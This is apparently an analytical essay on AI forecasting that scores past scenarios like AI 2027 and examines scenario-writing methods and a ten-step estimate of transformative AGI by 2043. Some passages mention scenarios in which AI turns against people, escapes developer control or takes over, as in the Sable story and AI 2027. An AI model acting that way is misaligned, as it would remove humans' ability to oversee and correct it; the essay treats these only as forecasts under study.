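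In a hypothetical example, uplift in the story rises from 1.3 to 1.5 over ten months, while real uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.3. Both grow by the same amount, but the pace is zero because reality has only just reached the story's starting point. Kokotajlo is right that a low pace here doesn't mean slow growth. But misjudging the present when writing a forecast is still an error, and the critic was right to count it.

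Uplift is also the hardest item to measure. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed for coding alone, an uplift of 2. He treated 1.04, the low end of a later METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at 4 on average. If METR's later and very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's progress is right, uplift went from the worst-graded item in February to one of the best within the year.

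### Steps that failed without stopping the story

The project graded the rest of the story by reading it sentence by sentence. These are some of the results from both rounds.

| In the story | In reality, according to the project |
|---|---|
| In mid-2025 companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct |
| By late 2025 the leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was more like 0–2 months |
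| By late 2025 the best AI is great at helping with AI research | AI helped a lot with coding and less with other research |
| Chatbots in ordinary use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Unclear, because of one incident in 2025 |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal insiders | Probably not, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not secure against AI agents |
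| By mid-2026 China has merged its leading AI projects | Apparently not |

In the 2025 incident, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 had limited the prediction to incidents that users did not provoke, and users provoked only some of Grok's behaviour.

Marcus was right that the scenario would not happen exactly as written. But if his claim were true of every step, the failures in this table should also have ruled out the main outcome, and so far they have not. AI systems kept improving without a Chinese merger or a company that was clearly ahead. The late arrival of strong research agents delayed later events, which is the milder of the two consequences Marcus described.

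Some failed predictions affect how the story is likely to end. The slowdown ending relies on OpenBrain's lead of a few months, and a company with a lead of zero to two months would have less time to make its AI systems safer. The failure of this prediction therefore makes that ending less likely, but it barely reduces the chance of superintelligence.

The steps that Marcus doubted most, such as AI systems turning against people and a population giving up without a fight, are set in 2027 and later, so events up to 2026 can't test them.

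### What a pace leaves out

When predictions are measured by pace, every failure counts as a delay. If something should have happened ten months into the story and has not happened after twenty, its pace is at most 50%. If it never happens, its pace gradually falls towards zero, but the prediction is never marked wrong. The project avoids part of this problem by grading events such as China's merger separately. But those events then don't affect the 70–90% figure, so a reader who sees only that figure won't learn that those predictions failed.

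The dates in the first table also depend on the assumption that one pace applies to the whole story. A reader commenting on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is really two stories, one in which ordinary progress continues until early 2027 and another in which AI then suddenly takes over most office work. The first could prove right without the second doing so. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of the early items were easy. They wrote that a long passage about how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

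How much the early record should move a reader depends on how well other views predicted it. Imagine a reader who gives the events of 2027 in the story a 20% chance. She thinks that the progress of 2025 and 2026 was 90% likely if those events are coming, and 60% likely if they are not. After seeing that progress, she should raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 90%) / (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%) = 27%

If she had thought the same progress only 10% likely without an intelligence explosion on the way, her estimate should have risen to 69%. The blog's author thinks the rival views differ little in their predictions until AI becomes much stronger. Lifland expects evidence to distinguish them sooner, but he thinks interpreting it will take care and worries that in practice people won't change their minds.

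Kokotajlo gives the pace little weight. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he was struck that the pace and three other methods of predicting when the automated coder will arrive gave similar answers, but he moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the pace. The same people chose the inputs for every method, which weakens the similarity as evidence. The team said it had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs but might still have been biased.

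Self-grading also leaves room for generosity. In the story, China's best AI in mid-2026 is about six months behind America's. One version of the August update puts the real gap at about seven months and another at about four, and both grade the prediction as "basically right". The second version also gives a reason to think four months is too low. Both figures are fairly close to six months, but it is hard to say what gap would have counted as wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that also marks its own predictions, tries to limit this problem by requiring each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. It graded its ten predictions for the past year as two hits, five partials and three misses, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

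More telling tests are still to come. For the end of 2026, the AI 2027 team predicted an uplift of 1.9, and its timing model implied that AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) contradicts the scenario, predicting that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". These predictions would be more useful if they included a number for "meaningfully", but they concern the part of the story on which people disagree.

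### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026, a period that is almost over. He wrote each year assuming that the previous years had gone as he described, as in the chain rule of probability. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the scenario.

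The most systematic scoring of this story is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers the first three years.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published totals for the middle two rows were 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of predictions that were completely right fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

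The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's later co-author. Lifland did not check all of them. The scores are therefore less independent than they first appear, and a second reader might well have disagreed with them. One of the predictions the grader found most impressive was that companies would build no substantially bigger models in 2024. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) described the same prediction as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed.

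Of the 35 predictions, 54% came completely true. If each had had a 54% chance and they had been independent, the chance of getting them all right would have been about 1 in 2 billion. Marcus gave AI 2027 a chance of 1 in 25.6 billion. Multiplying the probabilities in any long list of fallible predictions will give a similarly small number, even for a list whose grader thought its author had foreseen the pace of progress "remarkably accurately". Kokotajlo conceded this to Collier, though he thinks such stories are worth writing anyway.

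Kokotajlo's predictions about technology were the most accurate in their general direction. He described chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then systems in which several AIs check one another's work. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026, and they did arrive, but he was wrong about how. He thought companies would train them on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but companies mostly used mathematics, coding and web research.

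His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda to grow until the internet split into separate territories, each with its own censorship, and he imagined Mormons building a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payments. None of this happened on the scale he described, though he thinks the extent of AI propaganda is hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse.

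Vagueness can't explain Kokotajlo's whole record. "The hype is building", which the grader counted as a prediction for 2022, could hardly have failed. But Kokotajlo also wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a commenter pointed to a model from that year that had used about 3 × 10²⁵. The grader rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Every clearly wrong prediction was rated at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors came from taking risks.

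However, hindsight can bias difficulty ratings made in 2025. A better test would compare Kokotajlo's story with a similarly detailed one from 2021, and he invited anyone who claimed to have done better to produce theirs. Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in his Astral Codex Ten launch post for AI 2027, then listed several things that Kokotajlo had got wrong, but he did not offer a rival forecast.

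Kokotajlo never published the most distinctive part of his 2021 story, so nobody can grade it. In his unfinished draft of the year 2027, AI takes over the world. He later added a note about this to the story because he thought many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the published years about right.

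## Other AI scenarios and the labels their authors give them

Kokotajlo expects the details of his stories to be wrong, but he thinks people learn from such stories. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small," referring to AI 2027. Several other groups have published AI scenarios, most with a notice that the story is not a prediction. These notices apply to the exact story, and most of the authors still want readers to believe something about how likely its main outcome is.

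### What a writer learns from detail

Kokotajlo gave Sun three examples of ideas he would have missed without writing things out. As he wrote his 2021 story year by year, he had to ask how chatbots would answer questions about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he noticed that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a new reason to call for safety rules.

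The third idea came from the war games his team played while preparing AI 2027. Someone proposed that very advanced AI systems could build a reliable lie detector for humans. Two governments could then agree to treaties that neither could otherwise trust, because each could question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking them. The president in the game also used the detector to test his officials' loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

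The chance that the world will follow that game move for move is negligible, but AI lie detectors could matter in any future with both very advanced AI and a treaty to enforce. A fire drill is useful for the same reason. An office that rehearses a fire starting in the kitchen at eleven on a Tuesday morning might discover that the back door is locked. That exact fire will almost certainly never happen, but the door would be locked in any other fire too. If the office has a 1% chance of a fire each year and a one-in-a-million chance of the one it rehearsed, the value of the discovery depends on the 1%.

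Kokotajlo also values scenarios for showing where people disagree. In his workshops, participants spent three hours writing scenarios, then taped them to a wall in order from fastest to slowest. Two people whose stories match for three years and then diverge can see what they disagree about and when events should show who is right. He has had less success outside the workshops. The contest for alternatives to AI 2027 drew about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor.

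### Testing a policy by writing a story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, applies the same argument to policy. It challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. If they can't, the team considers that "a big red flag".

One of the team's examples is the aim of beating China in a race to artificial general intelligence. In a scenario where the United States wins by a year and China declares a national emergency to catch up, an author has to say what the United States does with that year, which the aim leaves open. Another example is retraining programmes for people who lose their jobs to AI. The author has to say which jobs these people will retrain for and how soon AI will be able to do those jobs too.

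The team also described a mistake in a draft of its next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and this became one of their real policy priorities. This is the best evidence in the post because it shows people changing their minds, though it is a single, self-reported case. Verification has been a central problem of arms control for decades, so a careful list of what a treaty needs might have exposed the same gap.

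A plan that passes the test has succeeded in one imagined future, which doesn't show how often it would succeed. The team accepts this and compares the scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client would reject a bid without a blueprint, but wouldn't award the contract just because the bid included one.

The result also depends on which scenario the judge finds plausible. The team uses AI 2027 to criticise laws that would make AI developers liable for harm. In that scenario, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters. Someone who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI would choose a scenario in which the courts still work, where liability would look much better. The team grants this, but replies that the two sides can then at least argue about which scenario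 is more likely.

Stories also make it easier to see the value of a bold plan than of a modest one. A measure that slightly reduces twenty different dangers might save more lives than a dramatic treaty, but seem to do nothing in almost any single story. Tversky and Kahneman similarly warned that thinking in scenarios leads people to neglect outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. The AI Futures Project says the test works best for "grand plan" proposals. It advises anyone with a smaller proposal to find a story in which the measure matters, then ask how much they had to distort the future they expect to make it matter.

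The team lists several drawbacks of its method. A scenario has to pick one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises the industry "with 38% probability". Readers can't tell which details are important and may argue about trivial ones. Writers can become more confident merely because they have been specific, since people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The team thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one story, because even a best guess may be unlikely. It recommends policies that would also work in many other futures.

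### "Not a prediction"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration and do not expect events to follow it. They distinguish predicting where a process will end from predicting its path. For example, someone can be sure that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where any of its molecules will go.

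On this view, the story can have a probability close to zero while its ending is close to certain, because the ending's probability includes every other route to it. But we know that ice melts in hot water from long experience and well-tested physics, whereas critics of the book dispute that nearly every route from superintelligence leads to human extinction, and a story about one route can't settle that. The book's claim is also conditional on someone building a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and doesn't cover how likely that is.

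*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next big scenario, was published in July 2026 and describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo's team introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Scott Alexander called it a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, which would give researchers time to make AI systems safe.

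But "recommendation" doesn't describe everything in the scenario. The team says that without the governments' action superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, which is a forecast about a world without the plan. The story also contains a conditional forecast, since it shows what the team thinks would happen if the governments followed its advice. The chain rule separates that forecast from the chance that they will:

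P(plan adopted and successful) = P(adopted) × P(successful given adopted)

If there were a 5% chance that governments would adopt the plan and a 60% chance that it would then work, the story's main outcome would have a 3% probability, but the plan could still be the best one available. A critic who says the two governments will never agree disputes the 5%, and one who thinks the pause would collapse disputes the 60%.

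The team calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but doesn't say how likely adoption would have to be. One commenter on the launch post admired the scenario but thought its politics needed more work. The commenter found it hard to imagine politicians accepting the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China by 2028, as the scenario requires, and thought it odd that the American government never takes over the AI companies, since a candidate might win votes by promising to.

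*Europe 2031* (2026), by Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and other AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, explains its label in more detail. It follows two fictional characters from January 2025 to March 2031, by which time Europe has almost lost control of its own future. In one scene, the American vice president tells European leaders to hand over control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, or lose access to American computing power.

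The authors write that the storyline is "not meant to be a prediction" and that "the exact dates and events are not the point". They ask readers to accept that this kind of future is "plausible enough to be taken very seriously". They also say they don't want to "hide from criticism behind a cover of fiction" and invite corrections. This is fairer to critics than a disclaimer alone, because it leaves the story's causes and effects open to challenge.

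It is still unclear how likely the authors think this kind of future is. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, read the story as a warning about a worst case. Other readers could take it as the future Europe should expect if it doesn't change course, since the authors call it an attempt to explain "what Silicon Valley is seeing and Europe is not". A worst case might have a 2% chance and an expected course more than 50%. "Plausible enough" could describe either, so nobody in 2031 will be able to say whether the authors judged the danger correctly.

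### A disclaimer and a falling market

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared in February 2026, just before a fall in the stock market, and carries a very clear disclaimer. It is written as an investment memo dated 30 June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. By the date of the memo, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak.

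The memo's preface says "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Citrini Research hoped to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely events that cause large losses. The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Shares in Visa, Mastercard and food-delivery companies, which all suffer in the story, also fell. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) also reported that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the memo described. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the dip as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

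The memo was not the only news that could have moved markets. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use widely, and IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their worst day since 2000. Investors were also worried about new American tariffs. The economist Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo may have played a role but that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

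The disclaimer clearly did not stop people from reacting. It may have weakened their reaction, but we can't tell, because nobody gave a comparable group of investors the same memo without its preface. Selling shares also doesn't show that an investor ignored the preface. Suppose investors thought a crisis like Citrini's would cut the value of shares by a third. If the memo led them to raise its probability from 2% to 5%, that alone would justify a fall in share prices of about 1%, even if they still thought the crisis probably wouldn't happen.

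Krugman points out that the memo contained no new facts. It may have reminded investors of a danger they had neglected, much as listing the ways an event could happen raises people's estimates of its probability. Or a well-told story may have made the danger look more likely than it was. The fall in prices fits both explanations.

Krugman compares the reaction to the memo with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which also included notices that it was a drama. He repeats the account of thousands of Americans panicking, though some media historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. His economic criticism is stronger. If AI makes the economy much more productive, prices fall and most people can afford to buy more, so he sees no reason for total spending to collapse. He couldn't think of a case in which technological disruption had caused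 a financial crisis the way the memo describes. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities published its own rebuttal within days, based on current economic data. The economic reasoning in a story can be criticized this way even if the story is labeled "not a prediction", and Krugman could dispute one step of the scenario without estimating the probability of the others.

### Sets of several scenarios

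Some organisations publish several scenarios at once so that readers don't fix on one. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from GO-Science, the British government's science office, contains five, built on five uncertainties. The office began the work to inform the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. It scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty. The table starts with the scenario in which AI is least capable.

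| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

With five possible scores on each of five uncertainties, there are 3,125 combinations, so the five scenarios can only sample them. GO-Science chose scenarios that would give officials difficult problems to practise on, not a typical sample. It deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable and any new British government policies. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. GO-Science states that "none of the scenarios will describe the real future", which will probably combine elements of all five.

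GO-Science uses the five scenarios to look for measures that would help in all of them, such as teaching more people to use AI safely. This doesn't require probabilities. But because all five futures are difficult, the exercise is a poor way to find out what a measure would cost in an easy one. It also can't show that difficult futures are more likely, although a reader who sees only difficult ones might well get that impression.

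The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a more elaborate method for *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. The team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, then narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded the sets it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with comments from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

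Each exclusion removes many futures at once. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could automate AI research, which eliminated 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. That rule is debatable, because governments might race to develop a technology they expect but do not yet have. The team also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy.

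The result covers far more ground than AI 2027. In Plateau, for example, AI research runs short of good data and progress slows, which happens in neither ending of AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. Yet one of its main conclusions, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is a judgment about probability. The team chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so the absence of a calm one isn't evidence for that judgment, which needs separate support.

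Considering several scenarios can also distort people's judgment of how likely each one is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, tested scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked forecasters to estimate the probabilities of possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan, with and without the exercises. After imagining in detail how different futures could come about, some forecasters gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen.

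The effect was strongest among those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, and weaker among hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. Foxes were better forecasters overall in his research, but they could see how almost any story might come true, so they raised the probability of one future after another without lowering the rest enough. Hedgehogs more easily dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory.

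For example, a forecaster might read a detailed story about each of four futures, exactly one of which must happen, and give them probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, a total of 140%. The usual fix is to divide each number by 1.4, which gives 36%, 29%, 21% and 14%, a total of 100%. This makes her estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate. If the last story was especially well written and had raised her estimate from 5% to 20%, the adjusted estimate of 14% is still almost three times too high.

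The repair also works only if the stories cover every possibility. The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings don't, because its team discarded many combinations. A reader who gives each ending a 15% chance gets a total of 150%, when the correct total is below 100%.

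## The ten-step estimate that transformative AGI by 2043 is under 1% likely

In June 2023, two forecasters, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, published *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps, estimated a probability for each and multiplied them to get 0.4%. Their paper is the most careful use of multiplication to argue that such AI is not near. Marcus never listed his eight conditions, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name all ten steps, defend each number at length and invite readers to substitute their own.

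Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had written his doctorate on possible successors to the silicon transistor. They entered the paper in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whose judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI", take human cost to mean $25 an hour, and require companies to have deployed it at scale before 2043. An AI as intelligent as any person would not count if it cost too much to run. Robots that could do most physical work would not count either if they cost more than low-paid workers. So their 0.4% estimate is consistent with expecting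 "stunning advancements in AI" over the same twenty years.

Each estimate in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column is the running product.

| Step | Probability by 2043 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
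| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause a critical delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause one | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not cause one | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not cause one | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not cause one | 95% | 0.40% |

Ten steps with a probability of 58% each would give the same answer. To reach the judges' range, each would need the same probability, between 79% and 92%.

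### From the human brain to $25 an hour

The lowest estimate in the table also involves the most arithmetic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimated how much computing the human brain does. An earlier estimate had assumed that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is one calculation. They thought this was far too low. They multiplied it by about 1,000 because, in one experiment, researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single real neuron. They multiplied by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they believed it computes even when it isn't firing. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second.

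They then priced that computing on the H100, Nvidia's best AI chip in 2023. They assumed it does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. An AGI that needed 10²¹ calculations a second would take a million of these chips and cost $2.5 million an hour, 100,000 times too much.

Better chips could close part of the gap. The computing per dollar of Nvidia's chips had been growing by about 27% a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would multiply it by about 38 and leave five years to manufacture the chips. The rest would have to come from AGIs that need less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that they didn't know how much an AGI would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten brackets, each about ten times the one before. The lowest was 10¹⁶ calculations a second or less, and the highest was 10²⁵ or more.

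The 16% comes from combining the two estimates.

| Improvement in computing per dollar | Probability | Most computing an AGI could use and cost under $25 an hour | Probability that it needs no more | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – | 0% |
| 10 times | 50% | 10¹⁶ a second | 10% | 5.0% |
| 100 times | 40% | 10¹⁷ a second | 20% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 10¹⁸ a second | 30% | 1.8% |
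| 10,000 times or more | 2% | 10¹⁹ a second | 40% | 0.8% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%. The 16% estimate excludes combinations that cost almost exactly $25 an hour, which have a total probability of 9.8%. Since each bracket covers a tenfold range, it would be fairer to include about half of that probability. That would raise the step's probability to about 20% and the final estimate to 0.5%.

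The electricity required is one reason to think that the saving must come mostly from software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an AGI needing 10²¹ calculations a second would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour on 2023 chips. A hundred million such AGIs would use power on the scale of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They were therefore more than 99% sure that if human-cost AGI existed by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain.

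One critic in the online discussion of the paper objected that AI systems could already match people on a range of measurable visual tasks with millions of times less computing than the estimate implied for the part of the brain that handles vision. One of the authors replied that they did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely. The critic accepted that the paper allowed for AGIs much more efficient than brains, but thought its 20% chance of a thousandfold advantage was too low.

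### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the method can mislead if it leaves out alternative routes or uses probabilities that are not really conditional. They suggest that Silver made the second mistake in his forecast about Trump, and they believe they avoided both.

The ten steps are meant to be general enough to cover almost any way of building AGI. Any algorithm that works would satisfy the first step, for example. The main exception is the assumption that AGI will run on ordinary transistors. The paper gives a chance of about 0.3% that a new computing technology will replace them in time. This figure is the product of a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can scale it up.

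They point out that conditioning makes several of their estimates differ from those they would give for the world in general. Based on other people's forecasts, they would have put the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at perhaps 30% and of a global war at perhaps 10%. They raised their figure for a severe war to 40% because a country whose rival was close to AGI might attack before it was too late. They then estimated a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042, which gives the 30% chance of failure in the table.

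They also avoided treating related steps as independent, as Marcus did. They gave chip factories a 51% chance of growing fast enough and power plants a 57% chance. Multiplying the two would give 29%. But an AGI that needed few chips would also need little electricity, so they considered seven cases, from tiny needs to enormous ones, and averaged the chance of meeting both needs across the cases, which gives the 46%.

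"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" also applies its steps to the year 2100 as a check, and gets 41%. The step about learning speed is no longer needed, because an AGI invented in 2060 would still have time to learn at human speed. The probabilities of most other steps rise to between 75% and 99%. The 41% result answers the complaint that the method can only give tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that 0.4% is right for 2043, because a method that was biased downward would also give a higher probability for a later date.

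In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders try to make their 0.4% estimate seem less extreme. They list 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which might suggest a neutral starting estimate of 2 in 22, or 9%. They concede that someone could instead list 20 successes and two failures and start from 91%. Listing 20 kinds of failure probably also makes failure seem more likely, because of the unpacking effect.

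### Derailment, before and after

The last five steps have a joint probability of 38%, so the authors thought there was a 62% chance that something would derail an effort that was otherwise going to succeed. One critic objected that this was much too high, given their other numbers. The authors gave the first five steps about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if those steps did happen, they would probably happen only just in time, leaving very little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere.

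One of the authors answered that derailments come before transformative AGI. Once the first five steps have happened, it already exists, and a later war can't undo it. The product should therefore read:

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = P(developed if nothing derails it) × P(not derailed, if otherwise on track)

On this reading, a pandemic in 2025 could belong in the second factor, so the critic's point about timing no longer applies. But the critic noticed that the paper often assumes AGI already exists when it estimates the risks, for instance in claiming that AI will make engineered pandemics more likely. The author replied that ordinary AGI, too expensive or too limited to transform the economy, would probably come years before transformative AGI and could create those risks.

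The critic had more success with the war estimate, which depends heavily on Taiwan. A world on track to expand chip production enormously would probably have factories in many other places, so an invasion would do less damage. The author called this "a great criticism" and said that their estimate was perhaps too anchored to where companies made chips at the time. But the concession changes the answer very little. Even with no risk from war, the product is 0.57%, and with no derailments of any kind it is 1.1%.

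The critic also questioned the estimate for regulation, since strict rules would slow the research in the earlier steps too. After the author's clarification he no longer necessarily disagreed with it, but he said that he would usually leave it out because, when he discusses AI risk, he wants to say what will happen if nobody acts to prevent it. Without a stated assumption, the same probability could be read as a forecast of what will happen or of what will happen without such action, an ambiguity that the AI Futures Project removed from its own forecasts in August 2026.

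His most damaging point was that the paper has five steps for events that could slow AI down and none for events that could speed it up. He suggested three: an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive superintelligent AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment. Suppose each has a 5% chance of getting a world that was behind schedule back on track. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the total is

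0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = 14%

which is more than 30 times the original answer. At 1% each, the total would still be about 3%. The critic admitted that worlds that miss the deadline may miss it by decades, so it would be harder to rescue a late project than to delay a punctual one. The author replied that they "didn't explicitly allocate probability to those scenarios", that doing so gives much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable" to do so.

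That is an admission that the list leaves out alternative routes, one of the two errors the authors had said they avoided. The paper does allow for some acceleration within individual steps. The chip step, for instance, includes a small chance that production grows by 85% a year for fifteen years. Adding all of the critic's 14% would therefore count some of that acceleration twice. But even a small chance of success by another route matters a great deal when the listed steps have only a 0.4% chance.

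### Steps that make up for one another

The critic who had questioned the brain estimate thought the whole structure was wrong, even with conditional probabilities. He compared it to adding up five random numbers, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The total has a 50% chance of being above its average. Requiring all five numbers to be above average gives a probability of 1 in 32, because it excludes cases where a very high number makes up for a slightly low one.

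The paper's own cost estimate illustrates his point. Requiring both that chips improve at least 100-fold (48%) and that an AGI need no more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second (20%) would have given 9.6%. The result was 15.6% because the table allows very efficient software to make up for mediocre chips, and vice versa. The paper allows no such compensation between the ten steps, so brilliant algorithms can't make up for clumsy robots, and an early invention can't make up for slow factories.

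The critic also asked what event the 60% for algorithms referred to, since almost any modern method might work with unlimited computing. The author said it was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with "realistic amounts of time and compute". That definition overlaps with the cost step. If "realistic" excludes AGIs that need more computing than a brain, five of the ten brackets disappear once the first step has succeeded, and the 16% becomes 31%. The author's definition isn't that precise, so this is only one possible correction, but it shows how an estimate meant to be conditional can unintentionally be partly unconditional.

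The 40% for learning speed raises a similar problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn skilled work over 20 to 30 years by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, takes as long as a human chef. So an AGI designed in the late 2030s that learned only this way would not be ready by 2043.

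The critic replied that a company could run tens of thousands of copies at once and combine what they learn, and that a person with general skills can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours. Since the first step assumes excellent algorithms, he expected training to take less than two years. The author agreed that learning time would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023, but said it would be if AGI arrived in 2038. He also pointed to self-driving cars, whose makers had to send fleets onto real roads because simulations were not accurate enough. Still, he was "pretty open" to a higher number.

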